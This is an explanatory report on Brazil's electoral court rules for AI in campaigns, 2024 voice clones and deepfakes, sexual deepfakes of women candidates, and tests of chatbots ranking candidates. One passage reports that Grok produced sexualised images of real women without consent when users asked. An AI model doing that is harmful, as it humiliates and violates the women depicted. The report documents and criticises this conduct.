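WhatsApp can influence voters without making them less informed. Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, randomly invited people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu to join WhatsApp groups run by political parties. Those who joined became better at telling true news from false, but also moved towards the party that ran their group. Joining a party's group is very different from giving up WhatsApp media, and Indian voters may respond differently from Brazilians. Still, the unchanged beliefs in Brazil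 are not good evidence that WhatsApp campaigning doesn't work.

The 2022 experiment provides even less evidence about AI, because AI-made election media was rare that year and the weekly screenshots recorded how much media people had downloaded, not what it showed. The findings therefore apply to media that was overwhelmingly real or manipulated without AI.

AI could expose voters to more false material by making it cheaper to produce, or it could make that material more persuasive. The Brazilian experiments suggest that more exposure alone would not shift beliefs much in a few weeks. A realistic video of a candidate confessing to a crime might persuade a larger share of those who see it, which would matter more. But the research cited by Brazil's data protection agency often found larger effects from simple visual fakes than from deepfakes. Researchers could test this directly by showing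 similar groups of voters the same false claim as a deepfake, a conventional fake or plain text, then measuring their beliefs again weeks later. Campaign chatbots would need a different experiment, because they can persuade people through text alone, which participants in 2022 were free to read.

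## The electoral court's rules on AI, 2024 to 2026

The electoral court (TSE) approved its first rules on AI in campaigns on 27 February 2024, seven months before that year's municipal elections. They required labels on AI-made campaign material, banned deepfakes, and made platforms liable for some of what their users post. The court added the rules to Resolution 23.610/2019, its main resolution on electoral propaganda, which it revised again in March 2026.

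### The 2024 rules

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) introduced the AI label in Article 9-B. A campaign that uses AI to create, replace, merge or otherwise alter images or sounds must state clearly that the material was "fabricated or manipulated" and name the technology used. The notice must appear at the start of audio and on every page of printed material. Still images need a watermark and a mention in the audio description, and video needs these as well as the opening notice.

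The label isn't required for improvements to picture or sound quality, for logos and graphics, or for customary campaign techniques, such as combining separate photographs of a candidate and an ally into one.

The same article lets campaigns use chatbots and avatars to communicate with voters, provided they carry the label. A bot can answer questions about a candidate's policies, for example, but it may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

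Article 9-C contains two bans. The first covers fabricated or manipulated content, with or without AI, that spreads plainly false or decontextualised facts and could harm the fairness or integrity of the election. The second is the deepfake ban. Nobody may help or harm a candidacy with synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person, even with that person's consent.

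The wording of the deepfake ban leaves out still images, which many definitions of a deepfake include. It also relies on the court's definition of synthetic content, which covers anything generated or significantly modified by digital technology, "including" AI. Read literally, the ban would cover some ordinary digital editing, perhaps including the re-cut *Jornal Nacional* polls of 2022. By contrast, campaigns must add the label only when they use AI.

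Breaking either ban counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, for which a candidate can lose their registration or, after the election, their office. It can also lead to a criminal investigation, and a judge can impose a fine even if the material has already been taken down. Judges normally have to find an abuse sufficiently grave before removing a winner, as in the 2018 bulk-messaging cases. One little-seen clip is therefore unlikely to be enough, even though the text of the rules makes loss of office sound automatic.

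Articles 9-D and 9-E require platforms to act against serious falsehoods about the electoral process without waiting for a court order and, in election years, to assess the risks their services pose to the vote. If someone has paid to promote such a falsehood, the court can make the platform show a correction to the same audience for free. During the election period, platforms also share liability if they don't immediately remove certain kinds of content, including hate speech, threats against election staff and unlabelled AI material.

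Under two further articles, local judges must follow the electoral court's rulings on falsehoods about the voting system when the same content reappears, even if someone has edited it to evade detection. The court keeps a public database of its rulings for judges to check. This extends the 2022 resolution's approach to identical copies, but it still works only for material a judge can find.

The resolution also broadened the definition of bulk messaging to include the coordinated sending of "variations" of the same content. A campaign therefore can't escape the ban by having a chatbot reword each message, although the rewording would make it harder for investigators to show that the messages were connected.

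### What changed in 2026

The court unanimously approved TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) on 2 March 2026. Kassio Nunes Marques, then its vice-president, drafted the text after the court received 326 suggestions from the public and regional courts. The main changes concerning AI were:

- **A blackout near the vote.** From 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. This applies even to labelled content.
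- **A different burden of proof.** If it would be excessively hard for a complainant to prove digital manipulation, a judge can require the person responsible for the content to prove that it is lawful. They must show how they used AI and that the information is true.
- **More liability for platforms.** A platform that knows of a removal order must also take down substantially equivalent copies without a new order. Its liability for AI content now covers breaches of all the court's AI bans, as well as missing labels.
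- **Limits on AI providers.** Chatbots may not rank or recommend candidates, and AI tools may not create sexual images of them, even if a user asks.
- **Compliance plans.** Platforms must explain how they will follow each rule, with deadlines and measurable indicators.

The court can also make agreements with universities to provide experts in digital forensics. This should help judges who have to decide within hours whether a recording is genuine.

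*Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by Article 19 and two Brazilian research groups, suggests that the blackout was a response to an AI-generated video that appeared hours before a 2025 city election in Buenos Aires. The video showed former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn. Nunes Marques said the rule was meant to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical point of the election.

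Boselli and colleagues also argue that the blackout may prohibit what was already illegal, since it adds little if the deepfake ban covers every synthetic voice or video of a person. They are largely right about audio and video. But the blackout, which applies to candidates and public figures, also covers still images, so it could make it illegal to post a labelled AI picture of a candidate that was legal to post two days earlier.

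The exemption for private messages and restricted groups also applies to the blackout, which leaves a bigger gap on WhatsApp. A campaign can't publish a new AI video of its opponent on the Friday before the vote, but the rule doesn't stop a supporter from sending one to relatives. Public groups are harder to classify, because they are not "restricted" in any ordinary sense.

The compliance plans also have a weakness, because the only consequence the article specifies for not having one is that the platform cannot register to sell election advertising. Boselli and colleagues warn that a platform could claim not to sell such advertising while letting it through in practice. They also feared that the plans would remain secret, a concern the court's July order on the plans partly addressed.

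The revision did not change the definition of a deepfake. The court adopted a narrower one only in September 2026, during the campaign.

### Chatbots that rank candidates

About 9.7% of Brazilians, and 13.3% of those aged 25 to 34, used AI chatbots as a source of information in 2025, according to a survey by the research group Aláfia Lab that Boselli and colleagues cite. Chatbots answer in private, so journalists and rival campaigns can't easily see whether the answers are fair to candidates.

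The research institute ITS Rio tested seven chatbots in March 2026, before the court published the new rules, and again in May. It called the project "Boca de IA", a pun on *boca de urna*, the illegal practice of canvassing voters on election day. The researchers opened a new free account on each service and started a new conversation for every question, so that earlier answers wouldn't influence later ones. They asked who was running for president, whom to vote for, and who would be best on crime, health or the economy. They also asked who was the best candidate for governor in five states and whether the voting system was reliable.

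The table shows the share of relevant answers in which each chatbot ranked or prioritised candidates. The figures come from ITS Rio's *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?* (2026) and *Boca de IA* (2026).

| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
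| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The average rose after the ban took effect, but Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. The average of the other six chatbots fell from 77% to 74%. Meta had replaced the model behind its chatbot in April, which ITS Rio suggests may explain the change. The samples are also small. Most of the percentages are consistent with eleven answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT's nine-point rise is a difference of one answer.

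ITS Rio counted any ranking of candidates, whatever the criterion, because there was no case law on what the rule meant. These figures therefore do not show that chatbots told people how to vote in three quarters of their answers. In one typical answer from May, Claude declined to name a best candidate, then listed the main contenders with their poll results. It is unclear whether that breaks the rule, because listing candidates in poll order is a form of ranking but also something newspapers do every day.

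Listing candidates in poll order can still disadvantage some of them. In May the chatbots rarely mentioned candidates from small parties. The chatbots' choice of sources also mattered. Perplexity cited Polymarket, a foreign betting site, which had Flávio Bolsonaro ahead of Lula by about 44% to 38%, although the first-round polls in the same answer put Lula ahead. When asked about the race for governor of Bahia, Meta AI described the candidates' support on social media and repeated slogans from both sides.

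ITS Rio found factual errors in 4% of answers in each round. The worst was Perplexity's answer in March that Brazil had no presidential election in 2026. DeepSeek listed a social organisation among the possible presidential candidates. The true error rate may be higher, because ITS Rio recorded no errors for ChatGPT even though one of the chatbot's March answers named Jair Bolsonaro, who was barred from office, as a likely contender.

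The share of answers with links to official sources rose from 12% to 30%. Providing such links is probably a better goal than refusing to answer. In March, Meta AI avoided ranking candidates by refusing most political questions, but it also failed to find any presidential candidates for that year. A chatbot could comply with the rule and still be useful by listing every candidate alphabetically, with links to their official programmes.

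Federal prosecutors have added the May report to one of their case files. The rule applies to the companies that provide chatbots, so enforcing it doesn't require finding the voters who used them. Prosecutors can ask the chatbots the same questions, although the answers can differ each time.

### The guide with the Attorney General's Office

The electoral court also agreed to publish a guide to using AI responsibly in elections, in partnership with the democracy observatory of the Attorney General's Office (AGU), which represents the federal government in court. Maffi (2026), in *TSE cria regras para uso de IA nas eleições*, reported on 3 August that the guide would address public bodies, parties, candidates and platforms. It was expected to explain the labelling duty and warn about organised groups that use AI to attack democratic institutions.

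The guide was to build on an AGU booklet from earlier in the year, which advised against deepfakes of candidates or officials and noted that the ban also covered dead and fictional people. Observatório da Democracia da AGU (2026) listed the study and guide among its projects for April to June, so the work began before the official campaign.

A guide has no legal force, but it can help a small campaign that can't afford a specialist lawyer. The partnership was awkward because the AGU is part of the executive and President Lula was running for re-election. Advice on labels is fairly harmless, but a government office's warning about who is attacking democracy is more sensitive during a campaign, even if justified.

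### Platform liability and private messages

Under article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, a platform had to pay damages for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that the article was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Two of the three dissenters, Nunes Marques and André Mendonça, later became the electoral court's president and vice-president.

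The decision set different standards for different kinds of content:

- For most unlawful content, a platform is liable if it ignores a notice asking for removal.
- For defamation and similar offences, a court order is still necessary. But once a court has found a statement offensive, platforms must remove identical copies when notified.
- For paid advertising, the platform is presumed to know about the content. It can avoid liability by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
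- For certain very serious crimes, such as attempting a coup, terrorism and racism, platforms must take preventive measures. They are liable for systemic failures, and one missed post is not enough.

The court kept the old standard for providers that do not interfere with content, which Boselli and colleagues call neutral. These include email and private messaging services, but messaging apps count as neutral only for conversations between people, which the constitution protects as confidential. A complaint about a private message is therefore not enough to make WhatsApp liable for it. It is much harder to argue that channels are private conversations.

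This distinction makes sense because private chats, unlike channels, are encrypted. Making the company liable for everything in private chats would push it to weaken encryption or scan messages on users' phones.

The ruling expressly left electoral law and the electoral court's own rules in force, so the new standards did not automatically apply to campaigns. Boselli and colleagues note that the 2026 revision contains no matching exception for neutral providers. They also find it unclear whether a platform's duty of "immediate" removal begins when someone posts the material, when the platform learns of it, when a user complains or when a judge issues an order.

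The revision is clearer about paid posts. Platforms must remove four kinds of these posts without a court order, including those with false claims that discredit the voting machines. They must tell the user why and allow an appeal, and the user can also ask a judge to restore the post. Boselli and colleagues welcome these safeguards but wanted them to apply to moderation more generally.

### Was the court making law?

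The Senate passed a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024. The bill, which would regulate AI systems according to their risks, was still pending in the lower house when the electoral court approved its 2026 rules in March. A law passed after that could not have changed the electoral process for the October election, because the constitution requires at least a year between such a change and the vote.

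Some critics objected to the court's involvement in this debate. In a February 2024 note on X, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), an anonymous user complained that the deepfake ban targeted the technology rather than its misuse, and that the court was again getting in the way of Congress. The note is a weak source, but the complaint is similar to the prosecutor general's 2022 case against the court's disinformation resolution.

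The court's defenders can point to the Electoral Code and the Elections Law, which authorise it to issue instructions. Article 57-J of the Elections Law also requires it to adapt the rules on internet propaganda to the technology available at each election. The Supreme Court upheld the 2022 resolution in December 2023, and its platform ruling later recognised the electoral court's rules as a separate regime.

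The court also had a practical reason to act. Itabira Online reported that Congress had passed no general law on AI or social media when the court approved the 2024 rules. A lawyer for the broadcasters' association Abratel praised the court for making effective use of the tools it had. Broadcasters compete with online platforms for advertising, so their support is partly self-interested. According to Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026), the court's own explanation is that it updates its resolutions every election cycle to improve them.

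The court did consult the public, although hearings are not a substitute for a vote by elected representatives. IDP's *Construindo Consensos* (2024) notes that the court discussed many of the 2024 changes in hearings that January. TSE's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024) records the court's answers to individual proposals, including one to fine influencers for taking part in politics before the campaign, which it accepted in part. In 2026, after strong objections at the hearings, the court dropped a proposal that would have let individuals pay to promote criticism of the government before the campaign.

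The legal dispute is over whether the rules exceed the court's powers under article 105 of the Elections Law, which bars its instructions from restricting rights or creating penalties beyond those in the law. The AI label requirement is fairly easy to defend as a detail of how campaigns must identify their advertising. The deepfake ban is harder to defend because it prohibits some material that deceives nobody. The ban's harshest penalty, loss of office for abuse, already existed in law, but the court decided that using a deepfake counts as such an abuse.

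### The same tools under two different rules

Coura, Liz and Gomes (2026) argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the 2024 rules treat similar uses of AI differently without a clear test. Article 9-B allows campaigns to create, replace or alter images and sounds with AI if they add a label. Article 9-C bans synthetic audio and video that create, replace or alter a person's image or voice, so both sides in a dispute over a labelled video can cite an article in their favour.

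In their view, the rules reflect a time when most deepfakes were face swaps on existing video, before text-to-video systems could produce a similar result. Voters can't tell which method produced a video, and the harm is the same, so the legal consequences shouldn't depend on the method.

The three lawyers belong to ABRADEP, an academy of electoral law, which sent the court a proposed revision for the February 2026 hearings. It would have divided the rules as follows:

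1. Using identifiable existing material to simulate a real person's image or voice would be banned, even with consent.
2. New AI-generated material that doesn't imitate a specific person would be allowed with a label.
3. False or seriously misleading content would be banned according to its effect, whether or not anyone used AI.

They also wanted stronger labels, with a notice on screen throughout a video, a narrator announcing the use of AI in the first five seconds, and a link or QR code to details about the tool and the campaign responsible.

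Their criticism of the two articles is convincing, but the proposed test has a similar problem. A system can imitate a real politician only because it has learned from recordings or pictures of them, and a finished video may not reveal whether its maker also uploaded a particular clip. A simpler test would be whether the video imitates a real person.

They are also inconsistent about consent. They first criticise the ban for covering authorised clones that could make campaigns cheaper or more accessible, but later support an absolute ban on simulating real people because consent might be coerced or given strategically. Both concerns are reasonable, but a rule can't fully address both.

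The court kept article 9-C as it was, which left two competing readings, according to Boselli and colleagues. The literal reading makes any synthetic voice or video of a person illegal if it helps or harms a candidate. The narrower one also requires the material to be highly realistic and appear authentic. An obvious parody could be illegal under the literal reading, while the narrower one leaves a court to decide how realistic the material must be to break the rule. Since candidates can lose their office over a deepfake, the court should have settled this before the campaign.

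### Bans, proof and censorship

In the study for Article 19, Brito warns that rules that only ban content or punish the use of AI are ineffective and can be used for censorship. The study recommends labels on AI-generated political content, fair procedures for removing posts and public education about digital media. Much of this resembles what the court requires, so the study and the court disagree mostly about prohibitions and penalties.

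The change to the burden of proof poses the clearest risk to truthful speech. Suppose a voter posts a genuine recording of a candidate discussing a bribe, and the candidate claims it is AI-generated. If the judge reverses the burden, the voter has to prove how the file was made and that its contents are true, even though they may have received it on WhatsApp without knowing who recorded it. Boselli and colleagues warn that campaigns could use the rule this way against authentic material, and that automatic AI detectors make too many mistakes to settle on their own whether a recording is AI-generated.

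The rule offers some protection against this, since the judge must give reasons and can shift the burden only when proving manipulation would be excessively difficult for the complainant. The rule also addresses a real problem, because the victim of a voice clone rarely has access to the maker's software or original files. A fair judge would probably demand much more from a campaign that produced a video than from a voter who passed on a recording, a distinction the text allows but does not require.

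Platform liability creates a similar danger, because a company risks penalties for leaving unlawful content online but usually faces little consequence for wrongly removing a lawful post. It therefore has a reason to remove doubtful material, especially just before a vote, when an appeal may come too late.

Nunes Marques denied that the 2026 changes were a package of threats and punishments. In his opinion accompanying the resolution, he pointed to new protections for handing out leaflets in public places and for spontaneous political expression in universities before the campaign. These are gains for free speech, but they concern offline politics and don't address the objections about AI.

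The judge who drafted the 2026 rules gave a better defence in an article for Correio da Manhã (2026). He argued that removing content after the damage is done isn't enough, and that democracy needs both freedom of expression and protection from fraud. His argument strongly supports acting quickly against a fake announcement, on the eve of a vote, that a candidate has withdrawn, but it gives weaker support to banning a labelled video that the person shown has approved, unless voters are likely to misunderstand the label or see a copy without it.

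## Voice clones, fake videos and sexual images in the 2024 municipal elections

The municipal elections of 6 and 27 October 2024 were the first test of the electoral court's AI rules. Researchers who looked for deepfakes found dozens of suspected cases across 5,568 municipalities. The most notorious fake of the first round, a forged medical report, did not require AI. Cloned voices were the hardest fakes to check. The clearest harm came from faked sexual images of women candidates, which the court's rules were badly suited to stop.

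### Cloned voices in Manaus and Maringá

In 2023, before the rules existed, a recording circulated in which David Almeida, the mayor of Manaus, seemed to call the city's teachers layabouts who wanted easy money. *Deepfakes e a crise de confiança na democracia* (Medeiros, 2026), a thesis that compiles reported cases, describes the audio as manipulated with AI. Almeida reported it to the federal police, so the case began as a criminal complaint rather than a dispute over electoral propaganda. He won re-election in October 2024.

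A similar fake circulated on WhatsApp in January 2024 in Maringá, in the southern state of Paraná. In it, a synthetic copy of Silvio Barros's voice said he was giving up his run for mayor and backing a rival. The regional electoral court ordered Meta to block the recording on WhatsApp and identify the IP addresses of the devices that had spread it, with a fine of R$100,000 for every hour of delay. Barros praised the court's speed and later won the election.

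It is unclear how Meta could have obeyed the whole order, because WhatsApp cannot search encrypted chats for a recording. Barros could easily disprove this fake by saying that he was still running, but the same recording would have been much more dangerous on the night before the vote.

### Disputed recordings in Fortaleza and Palmas

During the runoff in Fortaleza, people in WhatsApp groups shared a recording of a voice that sounded like André Fernandes, the candidate of Bolsonaro's party, the PL. The speaker fears that his opponent has overtaken him and talks about giving a lot of money to pastors and community leaders. Fernandes said the audio was AI-generated, complained to the federal police and accused his opponent, Evandro Leitão of the PT, of making it.

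Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024) reports that experts consulted by the fact-checking project Comprova disagreed about whether the recording was real. One thought the irregular rhythm and intonation suggested a generated, edited or imitated voice, while another concluded that the voice was Fernandes's. Detection websites also gave conflicting results. Leitão won by less than one percentage point, so the recording could have affected the outcome whether it was fake or real.

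The experts' findings conflict less than they seem to, because comparing voices shows only how closely a recording matches known samples of a person, and a good clone will match too. A very low score can rule out a genuine recording, as it did for the clip of Bolsonaro swearing at his wife in 2022. If the score is high, an analyst still has to look for traces of the software, such as odd pauses or missing breaths, to rule out a clone.

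WhatsApp makes those traces harder to find because it compresses voice messages, which removes some of the fine detail. Many recordings are also short and noisy, and a forwarded copy doesn't reveal who recorded it or on what device. With a video, an analyst can examine lips and lighting or search for the original footage, as fact-checkers did with the fake newscasts of 2022. Audio of a private conversation usually has no public original for comparison.

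On 23 September in Palmas, the capital of Tocantins, the mayoral candidate Júnior Geo broadcast on television a recording in which his opponent, Janad Valcari, supposedly called an employee an idiot. The recording also circulated widely in WhatsApp groups. Valcari said it was a deepfake, and the authorities were still investigating a month after the election, according to DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024). DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington.

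DFRLab uses the Fortaleza case to illustrate the "liar's dividend", the advantage deepfakes give dishonest politicians by letting them dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated. That seems premature, since nobody has shown that the Fortaleza recording was genuine. But the case does show why the tactic could work, because Fernandes only had to raise a doubt, and the experts could not resolve it before the vote.

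### Why courts disagreed about similar videos

In São Paulo, Tabata Amaral, a centre-left congresswoman running for mayor, posted a video that put the face of the incumbent, Ricardo Nunes, on Ken from the film *Barbie*. Nunes's party, the MDB, asked an electoral judge to order its removal and lost. In July 2024 the regional court unanimously rejected the party's appeal. It found that the video contained no request to vote for or against anyone, and that there was no chance voters would believe it was real.

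A month later, the regional court in Minas Gerais reached the opposite result on a much gentler video. Gustavo Galassi, a candidate for deputy mayor of Uberlândia, had marked the birthday of his late grandfather, a four-time mayor of the city, by posting a video of the two of them hugging. The video carried a notice that AI had created it. The court still ordered its removal because the ban covers dead people and, in the court's view, applies whether or not anyone is misled.

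The law school IDP compared 56 rulings by regional courts and found no agreement on what a deepfake was.

| Place | Content | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | Mayor's face on Ken | Allowed | Obvious joke with no request for votes |
| Uberlândia | Candidate hugging his dead grandfather | Removed | The ban is total, even with a label |
| Bela Vista | Synthetic narrator mocking potholes | Allowed | A computer voice alone is not a deepfake |
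| Gravataí | Two candidates as clowns | Allowed after an initial removal order | Crude montage made without AI |
| Cabo de Santo Agostinho | Edited video of a politician being booed | Fined | It gave voters a false impression |

The judges disagreed partly because those in Minas Gerais read the ban literally, while others thought its purpose was to fight disinformation and so also looked for realism or deception. The literal reading is more faithful to the text, but it has the odd result that an honest, labelled tribute is illegal while an unlabelled joke about an opponent is allowed elsewhere.

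Nearly all of the cases IDP examined concerned material posted before the official campaign, and courts disagreed about which rules applied then. The São Paulo court applied the looser rules of that period and treated the Ken video as ordinary political criticism. The Minas Gerais court held that anything banned during the campaign is also banned before it. In about a quarter of the cases, judges decided that the content was not electoral.

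The regional courts also had little guidance. The electoral court's public database of rulings was still empty when IDP did its research.

WhatsApp added another source of disagreement, because many judges would punish a fake only if it had spread, or was likely to spread, beyond a private conversation. IDP found this test in all 21 rulings that turned on messaging apps:

- In Santa Catarina, a court accepted that an AI-altered video put false and damaging words in a candidate's mouth. It imposed no penalty because the video had circulated in a private group.
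- In Rio Verde, in Goiás, a group of 108 people was too small to matter in a city with more than 150,000 voters.
- In Serra Talhada, in Pernambuco, groups with 308 members in total were large enough.
- In Potengi, in Ceará, the court treated influential local groups as if they were open social networks.

The size of a WhatsApp group is a poor guide to how far a message travels, since any member can forward it to other groups. Complainants rarely have better evidence of its reach because WhatsApp's encryption hides the forwards. A court in Paraná even rejected screenshots of a deepfake in a closed group as weak proof of who had posted it.

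ORF America's *Brazil’s Ambitious AI Electoral Framework Confronts a Test* argues that electoral rules not backed by a law are hard to enforce on encrypted channels. These cases suggest that a law would not be enough, because complainants would still have to prove who sent the message and how widely it spread.

### Fakes that campaigns made themselves

Candidates from several parties posted deepfakes openly. Bruno Reis, the centre-right mayor of Salvador, who won re-election, put his face on dancers in two videos set to his campaign jingles. The videos carried a "made with AI" notice on Instagram but not on TikTok. Data Privacy Brasil considers them a breach of the ban, although they were plainly harmless.

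Other candidates used fakes of journalists, as forgers had done in 2022. In Itapecuru Mirim, Maranhão, Ricardo Lages posted a fake of William Bonner promising good news from Lages's campaign. In João Pessoa, Eliza Virgínia used WhatsApp to share a fake of Bonner calling her the best candidate for the city council.

Supporters and anonymous accounts made fakes that helped or hurt every camp. On TikTok, an AI version of Bolsonaro endorsed Pablo Marçal, a right-wing influencer running for mayor of São Paulo, although the real Bolsonaro backed Nunes. In Mirassol, a fake Lula invited "leftists" to a party event for two candidates who were not in the PT. In Fortaleza, a manipulated television report linked Ceará politicians to the PCC, Brazil's largest criminal organisation.

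Judges usually tolerated crude satire. In São Paulo they let a candidate show an opponent in a jail cell, and in Tauá they allowed a video with a flying saucer. But the labelling rule had some effect. In Teresina, a judge suspended a campaign broadcast for not disclosing that AI had produced its music.

### The forged medical report against Guilherme Boulos

The most notorious fake of the first round appeared in São Paulo on the evening of 4 October, two days before the vote, when Marçal posted a medical report on Instagram. It supposedly showed that a clinic had treated Guilherme Boulos, the left-wing candidate, for a psychotic episode after cocaine use. The doctor named on it had died two years earlier.

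Boulos denounced the document as false the same night, and police experts soon found that the signature was forged. Electoral judges ordered the post removed and suspended Marçal's Instagram account for 48 hours. Boulos reached the runoff with 29.1% of the valid votes, less than one point ahead of Marçal, and then lost to Nunes. The three candidates were so close that even a small effect from the forgery could have changed who reached the runoff, but it is impossible to tell from the results whether it had any.

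The forgery was made by conventional means, and investigators could check it by comparing signatures and looking up the doctor. Neither method would have helped with the Fortaleza recording. Data Privacy Brasil, apparently referring to this case, concluded that the most damaging false story of the first round relied little on AI. Judges could act without the deepfake ban because the electoral court also prohibits fabricated content made without AI.

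The report was dangerous even though it was only a signed piece of paper, less vivid than a deepfake of Boulos might have been. It made a specific accusation, and a leading candidate with millions of followers published it when there was almost no time to answer.

### Sexual images of women candidates

DFRLab identified five women whom forgers targeted with faked nude or sexual images during the campaign, all in the states of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro:

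- Tabata Amaral and Marina Helena, candidates for mayor of São Paulo;
- Suéllen Rosim, the mayor of Bauru, who was running for re-election;
- Loreny Caetano, a candidate in Taubaté;
- Letícia Arsenio, a candidate for Rio de Janeiro's city council.

Their parties ranged from Amaral's centre-left PSB to Marina Helena's free-market Novo. IDP notes that none of the men running for mayor of São Paulo suffered the same kind of attack.

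In early September, Amaral took legal action after somebody put her face on pictures of an adult actress. On 7 September, an account on X posted two images of her, one showing her in Playboy bunny ears and the other in a swimsuit. They had 2,200 likes and 138 shares when DFRLab checked, even though a Supreme Court order had blocked X in Brazil. Later that month, the fact-checking agency Lupa found fake nudes of Amaral and Marina Helena on a pornography site, WhatsApp and Telegram.

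Amaral, Rosim and Arsenio went to the police, and all three cases were still under investigation at the end of September. IDP found no regional court ruling about sexual deepfakes by 19 September. IDP suggests that investigations may have been slow, that victims may have found the electoral courts hard to use, and that some may have feared more abuse or damage to their campaigns if they complained.

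#### Were women the main targets?

International IDEA's *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*, which covers the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico, found that demeaning AI content disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. However, Azevedo's *Deepfakes contra candidatas nas eleições* (2025) analysed 101 regional court rulings from Brazil's 2024 elections and found that white men were the most common targets.

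These findings are compatible. About 85% of candidates for mayor were men, so men would make up most of the targets even if forgers chose candidates at random. Court rulings also miss the sexual images, for the reasons IDP gives. Men mostly faced false accusations and mockery, while every known target of the sexual images was a woman.

Azevedo argues that deepfakes against women candidates are a form of gendered political violence, meaning abuse meant to show that women do not belong in politics. This term fits better than disinformation because a fake nude can humiliate a candidate even if everyone knows it is fake, while a fake confession works by making people believe something false.

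#### Why the electoral rules fit badly

For the same reason, an AI label does little good. Viewers learn from it that the picture is synthetic, but they still see the picture, and so do the candidate's family and colleagues. A label might even protect the person who made the image, who could claim to have been open about it.

The two pictures of Amaral on X were also stills, which the deepfake ban doesn't cover. A judge could instead use the broader ban on fabricated content, but that ban applies only to content with a false factual claim that could harm the election. A judge might also find that a pornographic image with no political message isn't electoral propaganda.

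Even when the rules apply, anyone who files a complaint about unlawful propaganda must show who was responsible, or that the candidate who benefited knew about it beforehand. IDP notes that this can be practically impossible when an image has many anonymous sources. The harshest penalty, loss of a candidacy or office, doesn't affect anonymous users who aren't running for office.

#### Criminal law and removal

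Brazil already had two relevant criminal laws in 2024. A 2018 law sets a penalty of six months to a year in prison for editing someone into a nude or sexual scene. A 2021 law on political violence sets one to four years for humiliating or harassing a woman candidate because of her sex in order to obstruct her campaign.

Law 15.123/2025, in force since April 2025, increases the sentence for psychological violence against women by half when the offender uses AI. The sentence rises from between six months and two years to between nine months and three years. The law cannot apply to the 2024 cases, because Brazil does not apply harsher criminal laws retroactively. It also applies only after the harm is done, and only if the police find the offender.

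Article 21 of the Marco Civil offers a faster remedy. A platform becomes liable if it fails to remove private nude or sexual images after the victim notifies it, even without a court order. IDP suggests that electoral judges could apply this article to sexual deepfakes. It would work for public posts, but not for copies in WhatsApp chats that the company cannot see.

#### Proposals since 2024

In May 2025, the federal government set up a working group on deepfakes. The group concluded that Brazilian law did not require developers of AI systems to prevent sexual deepfakes of women, according to the Secretaria de Políticas Digitais' *Relatório Grupo de Trabalho Deepfakes*. It wanted to add such duties to the general AI bill, PL 2338/2023. Under its proposal, a system could generate nude or sexual images of real people only if it identified the user and gave the user a way to indicate that the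 woman shown had consented.

The consent requirement is weak because a user can lie. Identifying users would be more helpful because it would give police a suspect, which they often lacked in the victims' cases in 2024. But it would create a sensitive record of lawful users. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer could also avoid both requirements.

A scandal involving Grok, the chatbot built into X, made the proposal more urgent. In late 2025 and early 2026, users replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women, and it produced sexualised pictures without their consent. In January 2026, Brazil's data protection agency, federal prosecutors and the national consumer protection office recommended that X prevent such images.

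In March 2026 the electoral court banned AI tools from making sexual images of candidates. The ban puts responsibility on the companies, as the working group wanted, but it protects only candidates. A journalist, or a woman still deciding whether to run, would have to rely on general law.

### How many cases were there?

DFRLab counted the incidents it found, and the others in this table counted court decisions. Medeiros cites the figure from the fact-checking agency Aos Fatos.

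| Source | Number | Period in 2024 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | 78 confirmed or alleged deepfakes | 1 May to 27 October | Searches for "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence" in news and social media, plus 290 public WhatsApp groups and 815 candidate profiles |
| Aos Fatos | 159 decisions on AI in propaganda | Up to the first round | Review of electoral court decisions |
| Azevedo | 101 regional court rulings | Municipal elections | Search of electoral case law |
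| Data Privacy Brasil | 60 decisions | 16 August to 7 October | Search for "artificial intelligence" in the electoral courts' database |
| IDP | 56 regional court rulings | Up to 19 September | Search for "deepfake" in two legal databases |

The student magazine Her Campus, the weakest of these sources, reports that courts judged 43 cases of AI use in the pre-campaign period in the first half of 2024 and found nearly a third of the uses irregular.

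The totals cannot be added together because the same case can appear in several of them. The counts of decisions also include cases with no deepfake. In Salgueiro, Pernambuco, a party complained about a deepfake, but the regional court ruled only on hashtags calling the mayor a liar. Medeiros quotes a prosecutor in Ceará who said that most of the lawsuits concerned parodies or missing labels, and that the most sophisticated AI had not arrived there.

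DFRLab's 78 cases came from 67 cities and included 48 videos, 17 audio clips and 6 images. The team could not confirm the format of the other 7. The largest group, 27 cases, accused candidates of crimes or misconduct, and 10 imitated journalists or news programmes. DFRLab counted disputed recordings such as the one in Fortaleza, so some of the 78 may be genuine or conventionally edited.

WhatsApp was the main channel in 25 of these cases and Instagram in 13. But Instagram appeared in 132 of the court cases that Aos Fatos reviewed, and WhatsApp in 52. Takedown orders work better on Instagram, so the court figures probably understate WhatsApp's share of the problem.

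### Did the predicted wave arrive?

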